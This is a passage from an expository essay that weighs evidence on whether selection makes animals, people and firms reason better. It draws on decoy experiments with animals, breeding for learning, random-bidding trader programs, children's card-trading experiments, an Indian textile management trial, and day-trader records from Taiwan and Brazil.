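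The researchers also concluded that males benefit from their choices because they tend to mate with the females that produce the most offspring. But this result appeared only after the researchers excluded one of the ten lines, whose females were very fertile but unattractive to males. And when they corrected for how readily the females accepted males, the correlation between males' choices and offspring was 0.004. The females may have done much of the choosing. In a separate test with decapitated females, which could not respond, males preferred the expected line in four of five pairings, so male preference has some influence. Still, the study is better evidence that mating in this species follows a ranking than that the males gain offspring by reasoning well.

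Individual wild fish have also resisted decoys. *Decision rules diverge between sympatric Featherfin cichlids* (Tomasek, Dunster and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests that the researchers made while diving in Lake Tanganyika. Males of these cichlid species build sand structures called bowers to attract females, and quickly remove anything that falls in. The researchers dropped in plastic shells of different colours and sizes and recorded which one a male removed first. When *Aulonocranus dewindti* fish had no preference between two shells, adding a third that was less urgent to remove shifted the preferences of only 3 of 14 fish in one version of the test and none of 12 in the other, over 599 trials in all.

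The researchers could not run this test on a second species, *Cyathopharynx furcifer*, because it already had strong preferences whenever colour and size conflicted. *C. furcifer* decided quickly and seemed to use one feature, while *A. dewindti* took longer and seemed to weigh both. The two species live in the same sandy bays and separated about 2 million years ago. Selection has evidently not made them decide in the same way, though choosing which shell to remove first probably matters less than choosing food or a mate.

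Other results are mixed even within one species:

- Bateson (2002) offered starlings three food sources that differed in how much the number of pellets varied. She found no violation of transitivity or regularity, but the birds preferred their favourite to their second choice more strongly when the third was present.
- Locatello, Poli and Rasotto (2015), in *Context-dependent evaluation of prospective mates in a fish*, found that female peacock blennies changed their preference between males only for certain kinds of decoy.
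- In *To eat, or not to eat*, a visible but unavailable food made free-ranging swamp wallabies compare the other two foods more often, but had no statistically significant effect on which one they ate.
- Ant colonies looking for a new home do not violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives in some situations, according to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*.

Hemingway et al. (2021) wrote that the conditions that produce violations are still poorly understood. A list of species that have failed a test may exaggerate how common failure is, because experimenters usually choose decoys they expect to cause violations. The worm experiment is less prone to this bias because it covered every pair of 28 options, and most of the worms' choices followed a ranking.

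### What a violation costs

These consistency tests measure the choices that selection has produced, but none of them measures steps 1 to 4. A violation is evidence against step 5 in the economist's sense, but it doesn't show that the animal has fewer offspring because of how it chooses. The jays gave up raisins to stay near the entrance, but nobody knows how much danger a jay avoids by staying 14 cm nearer to it. The foraging models in which a food's presence now indicates what will be available later predict violations even by animals that get as much food as possible.

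An animal can also lose food in the laboratory through a habit that helps it in the wild. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, starlings preferred an option that signalled early whether food was coming, even though it brought food less often than the alternative. Direct choices between the signals showed that the starlings understood the odds. They picked the signal that always meant food over ones that meant it half the time in 83% to 89% of choices, and picked the one that never meant food in only 4% to 6%. In the wild, a starling that learns early that a search will fail can leave and look elsewhere. In the experiment it had to wait anyway, so the information was useless.

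That explanation fits the behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure how much early information benefits wild starlings. Like Garcia's rats, these birds may be following a rule that works well on average but not in this experiment.

Some inconsistencies lose animals no food, even in the laboratory. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven starlings learned about options in two separate pairs. Two options from different pairs had the same delay before food, but one had been the better of its pair and the other the worse. The birds chose the one that had been better 70% of the time, and lost no food because the delays were equal. When two options had each been the better of their pair but one had a longer delay, the birds chose the slower one only 20% of the time.

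We can work out how large the loss might be for the frogs. Suppose a female would have 2% more offspring with B than with A (an invented figure), hears a decoy in half of her choices, and is 18 percentage points more likely to choose A when she hears one, as in the experiment. Her sensitivity to decoys then reduces her expected offspring by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.18%. By the earlier arithmetic, a type immune to decoys would take about 5,100 generations to grow from 1% of the population to 99%. A larger difference between the males would make selection faster. But if immune females took longer to decide, and predators caught enough more of them to cut their expected offspring by 0.2%, the immune type would disappear instead. An experimenter who measures only choices cannot tell whether selection would favor the immune type, or how quickly.

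### Breeding better learners

To find out whether better reasoning raises fitness, researchers need animals that differ in how well they reason, which they can produce by breeding. In the early 2000s, Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on two kinds of food, one containing bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered the same foods without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which food had been bitter therefore left more offspring. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected flies avoided the food that had been bitter much more reliably, and they also learned better about new foods.

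This is good evidence for step 1, because selection can't improve an ability unless animals differ in it and pass the differences on. It is weaker evidence for step 3, because the experimenters arranged for good learners to have more offspring, and good learners might not have more offspring in nature.

When Mery and Kawecki then made larvae compete for scarce food, those from the populations bred for learning did worse than those from unselected populations. Larvae in a crowded dish gain little from remembering where to lay eggs, so an ability they were not using seems to have put them at a disadvantage. Inbreeding, which weakens small laboratory populations, probably does not explain the result. The larvae still competed poorly after the researchers crossed the selected populations with one another, which should have removed the effect of inbreeding.

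Selection for traits other than learning may have the same disadvantage. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* notes that breeding fruit flies for fast development, or for resistance to disease or parasites, has made them worse competitors. Because an animal's resources are limited, strong selection for one trait may weaken others, but it doesn't always make the animal a worse competitor. Flies that evolved on poor food for 84 generations became better at competing for small amounts of rich food.

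*The quick are the dead* summarises similar experiments. Flies bred to learn better had shorter lives, and flies bred for better long-term memory died more easily from drying out. In a different worm species from the one Iwanir studied, males bred to learn smells better were less active and survived less well, but they sired more offspring, so they may have been fitter overall.

The costs can also be too small to measure directly. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitic wasps bred to learn quickly showed no loss in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of offspring. But when the selection stopped, the wasps' learning gradually returned to its old level. The paper takes this as a sign of a small cost that its direct measurements missed.

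Such a miss would not be surprising. If wasps commonly differ by 30% in how many eggs they lay, an experimenter would need about 14,000 wasps in each group to detect a 1% difference reliably. But a 1% disadvantage would change the ratio of fast to slow learners by only about 10% in ten generations. If learning declined faster than that, either the disadvantage was larger or something else contributed. For example, fast learning might depend partly on particular combinations of genes, which break up when animals mate without selection.

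*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* reports that earlier crosses between selected lines of flies suggested strong interactions between genes for learning. If so, a good learner can have mediocre offspring, which weakens step 1. The paper also lists three possible reasons why most animals remain moderate learners: selection may not favour better learning, there may be too little heritable variation for selection to act on, or better learning may do more harm in other ways than it does good. The breeding experiments make the second reason unlikely for the abilities they selected for, at least at the start of selection, but leave the other two open.

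### When learning is worth having

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested the first of these possibilities directly in 2009. Biologists often say that learning is useful in a changing world, but Dunlap and Stephens distinguished two kinds of change. Suppose orange-flavoured food is the better place for eggs in a fraction $p$ of generations, and that a fly's own experience points to the better place with probability $q$. As with the cues that Godfrey-Smith studied, learning beats a fixed preference for orange only if

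$$q > p,$$

and the gap must be large enough to make up for any cost of learning. If orange is best in 90% of generations and experience is right 70% of the time, a fly that learns nothing does better.

Dunlap and Stephens varied these two probabilities for populations of fruit flies over 30 generations. Some patterns of change selected for better learning and others against it. This result bears on steps 2 and 3 together. Learning from experience is "better reasoning" only where experience is a better guide than habit, and selection removes it where it isn't. The flies with a fixed preference were not irrational by the standards of their environment, but they could not cope if the pattern changed.

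In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a numerical learning task, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Later work, which *The quick are the dead* also summarises, found that large-brained females survived better alongside predators.

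Whether a larger brain raises fitness may therefore depend on the pond. If a large brain reduced the number of young by a hypothetical 15%, it would have to raise survival by about 18% to compensate, since 0.85 × 1.18 is about 1. Large brains might raise survival that much where there are predators, but in a pond without them the small-brained fish would probably have higher fitness. A bigger brain may also affect much besides learning, so the experiment tests steps 2 and 3 less directly than breeding for learning would.

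In all these breeding experiments, the researchers decided which animals would reproduce, or set the conditions under which learning would help. The experiments can therefore show cause and effect, but not whether natural selection outside the laboratory is strong and steady enough for step 4.

### Good learners in the wild

Bumblebees suit field tests because researchers can test their learning on coloured artificial flowers and then weigh the food they bring home. In 2008, Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka compared whole colonies and found that the slowest-learning ones collected 40% less nectar than the fastest. This appears to support step 3 strongly, although illness could have reduced both learning and foraging in the slow colonies.

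In a later study (2017), Lisa Evans, Karen Smith and Raine tested how quickly 85 individual workers learned, then recorded each one's foraging for the rest of its life. Fast and slow learners brought back food at similar rates and made similar numbers of trips per day. But fast learners foraged for fewer days, so slow learners collected more food in total.

The second study is the better test of whether learning helps an individual worker. Its implications for selection are less clear, because worker bumblebees rarely have offspring. Their genes spread mainly through the queens and males that the colony produces. A worker that learns quickly and dies young might still help the colony if she brings in food when it is most needed, but neither study counted new queens. Flowers also differ between places and years, and a bee has little to learn where every flower offers plenty of food.

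*The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants slow to abandon a learned association when experimenters reversed it lived longer in the wild than those that switched quickly. The paper describes this as a benefit of apparently poor cognitive performance. The performance may only look poor, because a bird that has found food under one kind of bush fifty times should not give up on it after two failures. Slow reversal could be good judgement in a stable wood, or it could accompany some other trait, such as caution, that kept the birds alive. We can't tell from a correlation which explanation is right, or whether the trait is heritable.

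Learning has helped in other settings. *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence* cites work in which grasshoppers that learned grew faster than those that did not. Faster growth usually helps an insect reproduce, but it does not measure fitness directly. To test steps 1 to 4 together, researchers would have to follow animals of known ancestry in the wild for several generations, measure how well each learns, and count its descendants. None of the studies described here does all of this.

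## Experiments with people and firms

Flies took about fifteen generations of breeding to become clearly better learners. People can change how they choose within an hour, so experimenters can expose them to competition and see how their errors change. A drop in errors could have three causes, which people who make the selection argument tend to treat as one.

Suppose 40 of the 100 stallholders in a market set bad prices, and a year later only a quarter of the stallholders do. This could be learning, if 15 of the 40 noticed that they were losing money and worked out better prices. It could be imitation, if those 15 copied a successful neighbour without knowing why his prices worked. Or it could be elimination, if nobody changed their prices but 20 of the 40 went out of business, leaving 80 stalls, 20 of them with bad prices.

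Learning differs from selection because it depends on stallholders who can already recognise and correct a mistake. Imitation can spread good prices without spreading the ability to set them, as with the respected hunter's technique. Elimination requires no ability from anyone, but the survivors are no better at setting prices than before. A researcher has to follow the same people over time to tell the three apart.

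### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, ruled out learning by replacing human traders with computer programs that bid at random. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for the good, and each seller had a private cost. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than its value and no seller could accept less than its cost.

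A market's efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the most they could have gained together. With this restriction alone, efficiency came close to 100%. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* notes that these markets were much more volatile than markets of human traders but nearly as efficient, and that their average prices and quantities were near the competitive level.

Suppose, for example, that one buyer values a good at 10 and another at 6, while one seller can supply it for 2 and another for 8. The largest possible gain is 8, when the first buyer trades with the first seller and the others stay out. If all four trade, the total gain is only 6, whoever trades with whom. Programs that bid anything from 0 to 10 will all trade eventually, so their efficiency is 75%.

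Now suppose that each buyer bids at random between 0 and its value, each seller asks at random between its cost and 10, and they meet in random pairs, drawing new prices each time. With probability 60%, the best pair makes the first trade. The other two can then never trade with each other, and efficiency is 100%. Otherwise all four trade, and efficiency is 75%. The average efficiency is therefore 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%, although no program tries to make a profit. The buyer with the higher value tends to trade first only because it can bid higher.

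A good market outcome is not evidence for step 5, because unskilled traders can produce one. An observer who saw only the efficiency of such a market might conclude that the traders were skilled, just as the accurate prices in Massari's urn market suggest well-informed traders. Elimination could impose the programs' one restriction, since traders who keep paying more than goods are worth to them run out of money, but the survivors would need no skill beyond avoiding losses. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder 2022) describes the random traders as a way to study market institutions, which is a better use for them than drawing conclusions about people.

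The result also depends on the market's rules. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced it and traced it to a previously unnoticed detail of Gode and Sunder's auction, in which the programs drew new prices after each trade. Without this resampling, a program that starts with a bad offer is stuck with it. In the example, if the best pair each draw one price and keep it, they trade only 40% of the time. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, avoiding losses is then not enough for an efficient market, and learning raises efficiency sharply. With resampling, learning slightly lowers efficiency.

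*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* objects that the programs are more rational than their name suggests, because every trade they make leaves them better off. That is true, but making only beneficial trades is far less rationality than a defender of step 5 wants. Making traders more intelligent does not always help, either. The simulations in *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* used smart traders, and efficiency was higher when the rules restricted them more. A smart buyer who holds out for a better price may end up without a trade.

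### Losing money to an experimenter

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern known as preference reversal. Suppose a woman prefers a 90% chance of $4 to a 30% chance of $14, but values the first at $3.50 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy the safe bet back for $3.50. This series of trades, called a money pump, leaves her with neither bet and $1.50 less than she started with.

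Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, repeatedly arbitraged people with such preferences in this way, and the reversals subsided. The participants changed their answers without first losing all their wealth, so the cause was learning rather than elimination.

People can also learn to stop reversing their preferences without an arbitrageur. After five rounds of an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, people's bids generally agreed with their choices. People who first watched a series of bets play out also stopped reversing their preferences, though they had lost nothing. So people may be learning what the bets are worth, and losses may be only one way to learn it.

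It is less clear how much a victim of arbitrage learns. The woman in the example can stop her losses by naming a lower price for the long shot or refusing to deal with that trader. Neither requires her to become consistent about anything else. The important question for step 5 is whether people who become more consistent in one market also become more consistent outside it.

### Learning or leaving

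People randomly given one of two similar objects accept an offer to swap it for the other less often than standard theory predicts. The economist John List found in 2003 that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market did not have this reluctance, as Engelmann and Hollard (2010) recount in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*. But comparing dealers with novices can't show whether trading removed the dealers' reluctance or whether reluctant people gave up dealing or never started.

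Engelmann and Hollard also questioned what the dealers had learned. People may keep an object because they are unsure which one they prefer or because they are unsure about trading itself, and Engelmann and Hollard conjectured that uncertainty about trading matters more. If so, the dealers may mainly have become comfortable with trading, which need not make them better at other choices.

List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, tried to separate learning from selection with an experiment on children aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall. Some of the children had come for a sports card show, and others were visiting the mall for other reasons. Each child chose one combination of juice boxes and bags of chips on each of 11 sheets, and received the combination they had chosen on one of them.

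The researchers counted contradictions between the choices. For example, suppose a girl takes 2 bags and 3 boxes when she could have had 4 bags and 2 boxes. She evidently prefers her choice to 3 bags and 2 boxes, since that is less than what she turned down. On another sheet she takes 3 bags and 2 boxes when she could have had 2 bags and 4 boxes, which implies the opposite preference. No fixed ranking that puts more food above less is consistent with both choices.

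Children who took part in the card market averaged 1.7 violations of this kind, compared with about 4.5 for the others. To test whether the market caused the difference, List and Millimet gave about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia to half of the children who were not in the market. They assigned the gifts by the hour at which each child visited the mall. They chose the cards with the dealers' help, so that the children would find someone to trade with.

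Seven months later they tested the children again, this time with gum and candy bars. The 104 children who returned had changed as follows.

| Children | Number | Average change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Gift, became regular traders | 19 | −3.6 |
| Gift, traded only what they had received | 21 | −0.4 |
| Gift, never traded | 2 | +5 |
| No gift, stayed out of the market | 23 | +0.1 |
| No gift, entered the market anyway | 8 | about −4 |
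| Already in the market | 31 | almost −0.5 |

Among children who received a gift and went on to trade, violations fell by an average of 1.9. This was an improvement of 2.0 compared with children who had no gift and stayed out, a difference that would arise by chance about 8% of the time if trading had no effect. List and Millimet also estimated that being in the market was associated with 2.3 fewer violations among all the children, but only 1.3 fewer among those who had started outside it. They inferred that about half of the original gap came from which children join the market and half from learning. Violations fell by about half of one per year of age, so an effect of 1.3 would equal about two and a half years of growing up.

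These figures are weaker evidence of learning than they seem, because the children chose whether and how much to trade. The eight who entered without a gift also improved a great deal, so the children who take to trading may be those whose reasoning is developing fastest. Only the gifts were assigned at random. The 42 returning children who had received one averaged 2.95 violations at the end, and the 31 who had not averaged 3.45. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be luck.

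List and Millimet's own estimate based on who was offered the gift was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They gave more weight to their other estimates because a test found no sign that the children's choices had biased those estimates, but with so few children the test could have missed a bias. Only 104 of the original 277 children returned, and they may have differed from those who didn't. In the published version, which covers more than 800 subjects, List and Millimet claim more cautiously that the market promotes one form of rationality, consistent preferences.

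If the effect is real, it is some evidence for step 5, since dealing in cards made children more consistent about snacks. List and Millimet mention that the children could have learned from their own losses or by copying experienced traders, but the experiment can't show which. If the same children became more consistent, elimination can't be the whole explanation.

They also tested whether inconsistent people make a market work badly. In each of four sessions, twelve children aged 12 to 14 bought cards from twelve dealers. Moustaches drawn on the cards made them worthless outside the experiment. Each buyer's instruction card stated the most she should pay, and each seller's stated the least he should accept. These values changed every round. Economic theory predicted seven sales at $13 to $14, for a total gain of $37.

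Average prices were in this range in all four sessions, including the one with inexperienced children who had made many inconsistent choices. These buyers were real people, unlike Gode and Sunder's programs, and the market again came close to its best outcome. But the sellers were professional dealers, and the market was less efficient in an earlier experiment by List in which both sides were novices.

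Experience affected who gained. In the last round, the experienced and consistent buyers made $21.00 in total, and the dealers made $14.00. The experienced but inconsistent buyers made $20.50, and their dealers made $15.50. Consistency was therefore worth about 50 cents to twelve buyers, or about four cents each. There was only one session of each kind, so the true difference could be larger or favour the inconsistent buyers. Still, these results show no sign of the strong reward for consistency that step 3 requires.

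### When a few people move the outcome

Inconsistent buyers hardly affected the price of the cards, but a few people who reason badly can sometimes change what everyone else does. Fehr and Tyran (2005) argue in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* that whether this happens depends on how people respond to one another. Actions are strategic complements if each person has a reason to do more when others do more, and strategic substitutes if each person has a reason to do less.

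Suppose the equilibrium price is 10, but a share $s$ of sellers keep charging 20 out of habit. The others choose the price that earns them most, which moves by $b$ units for each unit by which the average price changes. The average price then exceeds 10 by

$$\frac{10\,s}{1 - b(1-s)}.$$

If $b$ is 0.9, the prices are complements. When 10% of sellers are stuck at 20, the average rises to about 15.3. The rational sellers charge 14.7, because undercutting everyone by a wide margin would lose them money. If $b$ is −0.9, the same 10% of sellers raise the average only to about 10.6, because the rational sellers lower their prices in response. When that response is stronger, even a rational minority can offset most of the error. If $b$ is −4 and 60% of sellers are stuck at 20, the other 40% charge only 0.8, which keeps the average at 12.3 instead of the 16 it would be if they charged 10.

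With complements, a seller who knows that the price should be 10 gains nothing by charging it. She does best by predicting other people's mistakes and going along with them. Step 3 still rewards a kind of good reasoning, but selection for it would not correct the price while others kept making the mistake.

Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested how quickly people reached a new equilibrium. Participants adjusted extremely quickly when their prices were substitutes but very slowly when they were complements, and the slow adjustment had fairly large effects on real outcomes. With substitutes, people looked ahead and revised their forecasts readily, whereas with complements they relied on past prices. Their forecasts were therefore considerably more rational with substitutes. An observer who saw only that market might attribute the rational forecasts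 to the people, although much of the rationality came from the kind of game they were playing.

### Advice for Indian textile firms

All these experiments gave people a clear task and results within minutes or months. A factory owner may find it much harder to tell which decisions are losing money. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested whether large Indian textile firms were missing profitable ways to run their plants. The experiment ran from 2008 to 2010 and covered 28 plants in 17 firms that made woven cotton fabric. Consultants examined both the treatment and control plants and recommended improvements, but they helped managers carry out the recommendations only in the treatment plants, which were chosen at random.

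Innovation Growth Lab, an organisation that promotes trials of business policy, reports that the extra help cut quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Output rose by 9.4% and productivity by about 17%. Profit rose by an estimated $325,000 a year. The consultants said the firms would have had to pay about $250,000 for the advice, which the extra profit would have covered in about nine months. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants, which is good evidence for step 3.

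Bloom and colleagues concluded that the owners had not done this already mainly because they lacked information. According to *Does Management Matter?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, firms often did not know that many of the practices existed, or did not appreciate how much they could help. But hearing about a good practice was often not enough. The control plants received recommendations too, yet firms that got only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings.

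Competition had not removed the badly managed firms either. Bloom and colleagues attributed this to limits on managers' time. A well-run firm takes business from its rivals by expanding, and it can't expand far if its managers have no time to run more plants. So the advantage in step 3 was large, but step 4 was weak.

A defender of the selection argument could answer that the firms had differed too little for competition to select among them. If no local firm uses a practice, no firm can lose to a rival that does, and in Alchian's phrase all the competitors may be loafing. The failure would then be in step 1. But the trial itself created these differences, and *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) still found a large gap in management practices between the treatment and control plants nine years after the experiment. Competition from better-run rivals had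 neither driven out all the firms with worse management nor made them catch up.

Many of the practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms. We would expect this if imitation depends on access to the plant. An owner can send a manager from one of his plants to another, but a rival can't easily see how a plant records its defects or controls its inventory. Selection by imitation may therefore work better for visible features such as prices and products than for methods inside a factory.

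Even the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The most cited reasons included managers leaving and directors lacking time. If practices disappear at a steady rate, losing half in nine years means losing about 7.4% a year. If a practice could spread only through the growth of the plants that used it, those plants would have to grow about 8% a year faster than the others just to keep the practice as common as before. Like faulty copying, this loss can make a profitable practice rarer even if it stays just as profitable.

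The advice nonetheless had lasting effects beyond the practices themselves. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the treated plants had cut their workforce by a quarter and had 26.7% more looms per employee. Seven years after the programme ended, firms that had received the full help were more likely to be using consultants and had better practices in areas the programme had not covered, such as marketing. Some owners seem to have learned that outside advice was worth paying for, which they had not learned from years of competition.

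## Records of traders, firms and research

The trial in India showed that badly run mills could stay in business for years, but it covered only 17 firms. Stock exchanges and census offices have records of many thousands of competitors over decades, and researchers can use them to see who lost, who left and who came in afterwards, which is the subject of step 4. But nobody assigned the competitors' strategies at random, so it is harder to tell why the losers lost.

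### Households that trade a lot

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Barber and Odean studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the market returned 17.9%. They thought overconfidence could explain why people traded so much when it lowered their returns.

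A gap of 6.5 percentage points a year is far larger than most advantages considered so far. Even so, an investor who earned the market return would need about 12 years to double her wealth relative to one of these households, and about 160 years to raise her share of their combined wealth from 1% to 99%.

The households may not have been overconfident. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, built a model of rational households that pay a cost whenever they adjust their portfolios, and it reproduced the pattern Barber and Odean found. For example, a family with an unsteady income might sell shares in bad months and buy them back in good ones. It would then trade often and pay a lot in fees without overestimating its skill.

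This explanation is much less plausible for day traders, because hardly anyone buys and sells the same share on the same day to cover living expenses.

### Day traders in Taiwan

*Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used the Taiwan Stock Exchange's complete records from 1992 to 2006, which identify the trader in every transaction. In an average month, almost 140,000 individuals day traded, just under 1% of the adult population. As a group, they lost money after costs in each of the 15 years. The average loss on a day's trades was 0.07% before fees and taxes and 0.24% after. A trader who lost 0.24% of her capital every trading day would be down 38% after 200 days.

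Some economists had argued that it can be rational to start trading even though most beginners lose money. Beginners don't know whether they have talent until they try. Those who lose can quit before losing much, while the few who are good stay and earn profits for years. In this version of the selection argument, bad traders leave because they learn they lack talent, rather than because they go bankrupt. Barber and colleagues could test a consequence of this argument.

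Suppose 100 people start trading each year. Ninety have no talent, lose 1 unit and quit after a year. Ten have talent and earn 1 unit a year for 12 years. The average beginner can expect a lifetime profit of (120 − 90)/100 = 0.3 units, so trying is worthwhile. Once the market has settled, it contains 90 untalented traders and 120 talented ones, who together make 30 units a year. If the talented earned only half a unit a year, the average beginner would expect to lose 0.3 units, and the traders together would lose 30 units a year. So when entry and exit are stable, the traders' combined yearly profit has the same sign as the average beginner's expected lifetime profit. In Taiwan the combined profit was negative every year, so the average beginner did not have good reason to start, though a few people with unusual abilities may have.

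Among people who had day traded on at least 10 days, 44% were still day trading a year later, 24% after two years and 15% after three. Traders who lost money quit more often than those who made money, but the size of their losses made little difference unless they lost heavily. Those who had been losing 0.25% to 0.30% a day, slightly more than the average loss, were only 6% more likely to quit than those who were breaking even. Those losing 0.85% to 0.90% a day were 72% more likely to quit.

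Barber and colleagues emphasise that experienced losers persisted almost as much as experienced winners. Among traders with at least 50 days of day trading, 95.3% of the unprofitable ones and 96.4% of the profitable ones traded again within the next 12 months. These figures understate the difference because the researchers sorted the traders afresh every month, so the gap accumulates. If 4.7% of the losers and 3.6% of the winners left each month, 56% of the losers and 64% of the winners would remain after a year.

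Selection at this rate is still slow. With no newcomers and nobody moving between the groups, the ratio of winners to losers would take five years to double, and winners would take about 67 years to go from 1% of traders to 99%. But newcomers kept arriving, and from 1995 to 2006 the share of day traders with at least 10 days' experience and a profit to date stayed at about 5%. If bad traders had been quitting faster than new ones arrived, that share would have grown.

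More people began day trading after the market had risen and after weeks when existing day traders had done well. Barber and colleagues suggest that successful traders boast to their friends. If so, newcomers hear about the winners and not the losers, and imitation brings in people with no particular talent. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), the published version of the paper, reports that people with a history of losses accounted for 74% of day trading, and that 97% of day traders were likely to lose money in future.

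### Bad luck, bad judgement or fun

Day traders in Taiwan differed in skill, and a long record of losses was a good reason to expect more. If only luck separated them, past losers would later have done as well as past winners, but they did worse. People who had day traded on more than 80 days in the previous year and lost money made a profit as a group on only 920 of the next 3,728 trading days studied. People who had made money on more than 40 days of trading went on to earn enough to cover their costs.

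These losses still don't show that the traders had false beliefs. Some of them may have enjoyed trading and accepted their losses as what they paid for it. When Taiwan introduced a national lottery, trading on the exchange fell by about a quarter, which suggests that many people had been trading to gamble. Barber and colleagues answer that day trading is a poor lottery, because its yearly returns had no long tail of huge wins, and someone hoping for one could have bought a single volatile share with less effort. This is a good reply to the idea that people traded for a small chance of a fortune, but it doesn't rule out that they enjoyed trading. Barber and colleagues say that they cannot separate overconfidence from entertainment, and that the two probably go together, because a game is more fun for someone who expects to win it.

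Someone who knows the odds and chooses to pay for the enjoyment of trading is instrumentally rational. The Taiwanese records are therefore strong evidence that money-losing strategies survive in a real market, but weaker evidence that irrational people survive there.

Currency traders provide more direct evidence of bad reasoning. In *Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking* (Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya, 2016), past results did not predict future ones, yet traders, especially novices, made much larger trades after a winning week than after a losing one. Enjoyment alone doesn't explain why last week's luck would affect the size of their trades so much, though traders who have just won may feel freer to gamble with their winnings.

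### Brazil's supply of new traders

Between 2013 and 2015, 19,646 Brazilians began day trading stock-index futures, according to CXO Advisory's *Day Trading a Bust?*. The Motley Fool's *Tempted by day trading?* (2019) reports that 1,551 of them, about 8%, continued for more than 300 days. Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti found in *Day trading for a living?* that 97% of those who continued lost money, and in their 2020 revision that only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. These results conflict with the selection argument, which implies that the traders who lasted should have been the good ones.

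The Motley Fool also reports that the proportion of successful traders fell as the number of days they traded rose, and concludes that people got worse with practice. But the proportion could fall without any change in skill, because good luck is less likely to outweigh an average loss over a longer period. If a trader's average loss per day is a tenth of the typical swing in her daily results, she has a 38% chance of being ahead after 10 days and a 4% chance after 300.

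Even the best result is hard to interpret. The top earner made an average of $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, that average is about two standard errors above zero. If 1,551 people with no skill had traded without costs, about 28 would have done as well by chance, relative to the variability of their own daily earnings.

Traders also seem to respond to the wrong signal when they decide whether to quit. LeCompte's *What Makes Day Traders Give Up?* summarises a later study of 39,744 Brazilian traders. Whether they quit was related to whether their last day was profitable and how often they had won, but not to how much they had lost or whether they were ahead overall. A trader who makes $10 on nine days out of ten and loses $150 on the tenth is $60 poorer every ten days, but he wins often and his last day was usually profitable. Quitting on this basis would keep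 him in the market and remove someone who loses $10 on nine days and makes $150 on the tenth, for a gain of $60.

*As pandemias de COVID-19 e de day trade no Brasil* (Chague and Giovannetti, 2025) provides the newest figures. The number of individuals day trading futures roughly doubled within months of the pandemic's start, to about 100,000 a day. From March 2020 to the end of 2023, 968,512 people took part and together lost 9.9 billion reais before costs and taxes. Day traders as a group lost money on 96.4% of trading days after the pandemic began and on 95.8% before it. The number of traders began to fall gradually in 2022 but stayed above its pre-pandemic level.

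Most of these people had other income. The average loss was 10,200 reais, or about 220 reais a month over the period. Doctors lost an average of 34,900, students 3,600 and taxi and other passenger drivers 3,700, and no occupation made money on average. In the market selection theorems, a trader's wealth comes only from the market, so anyone who keeps losing ends up with nothing. But a trader with a salary can replace what she loses. If she pays 500 reais a month into her account and loses a tenth of the balance each month, the balance will settle at about 5,000 reais, and she can go on losing 500 a month until she retires.

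Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009) calculated in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* that trading cost Taiwan's individual investors 3.8 percentage points of return a year, or 2.8% of the country's personal income. Institutions gained 1.5 points a year, and half of their profits went to foreign institutions, according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*. Wealth did move to the better traders, as expected from step 3, but individual investors can replace losses of this size from their wages and keep trading.

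New entrants have a similar effect on the number of traders. If 1,000 people start each month and 6.6% of those in the market leave each month, the market settles at about 15,000 traders. Doubling the rate at which they quit would halve that number. How many bad traders remain depends as much on what attracts new ones as on how quickly the old ones fail. In Brazil, people started trading partly because they were stuck at home and needed money.

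### Productivity and management

Firms usually can't rely on a salary from elsewhere, so competition should be harder on them, yet their productivity varies widely. Chad Syverson reported in 2004 that, within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. They estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India if capital and labour were distributed among plants as efficiently as in the United States.

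Some of this spread comes from errors in the data, since a plant that underreports its workers looks more productive than it is. Some of it is temporary, as studies typically find that a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At 70%, only about 17% of a gap remains after five years, which means that many of the plants at the bottom in any one year are there because of temporary problems rather than poor management.

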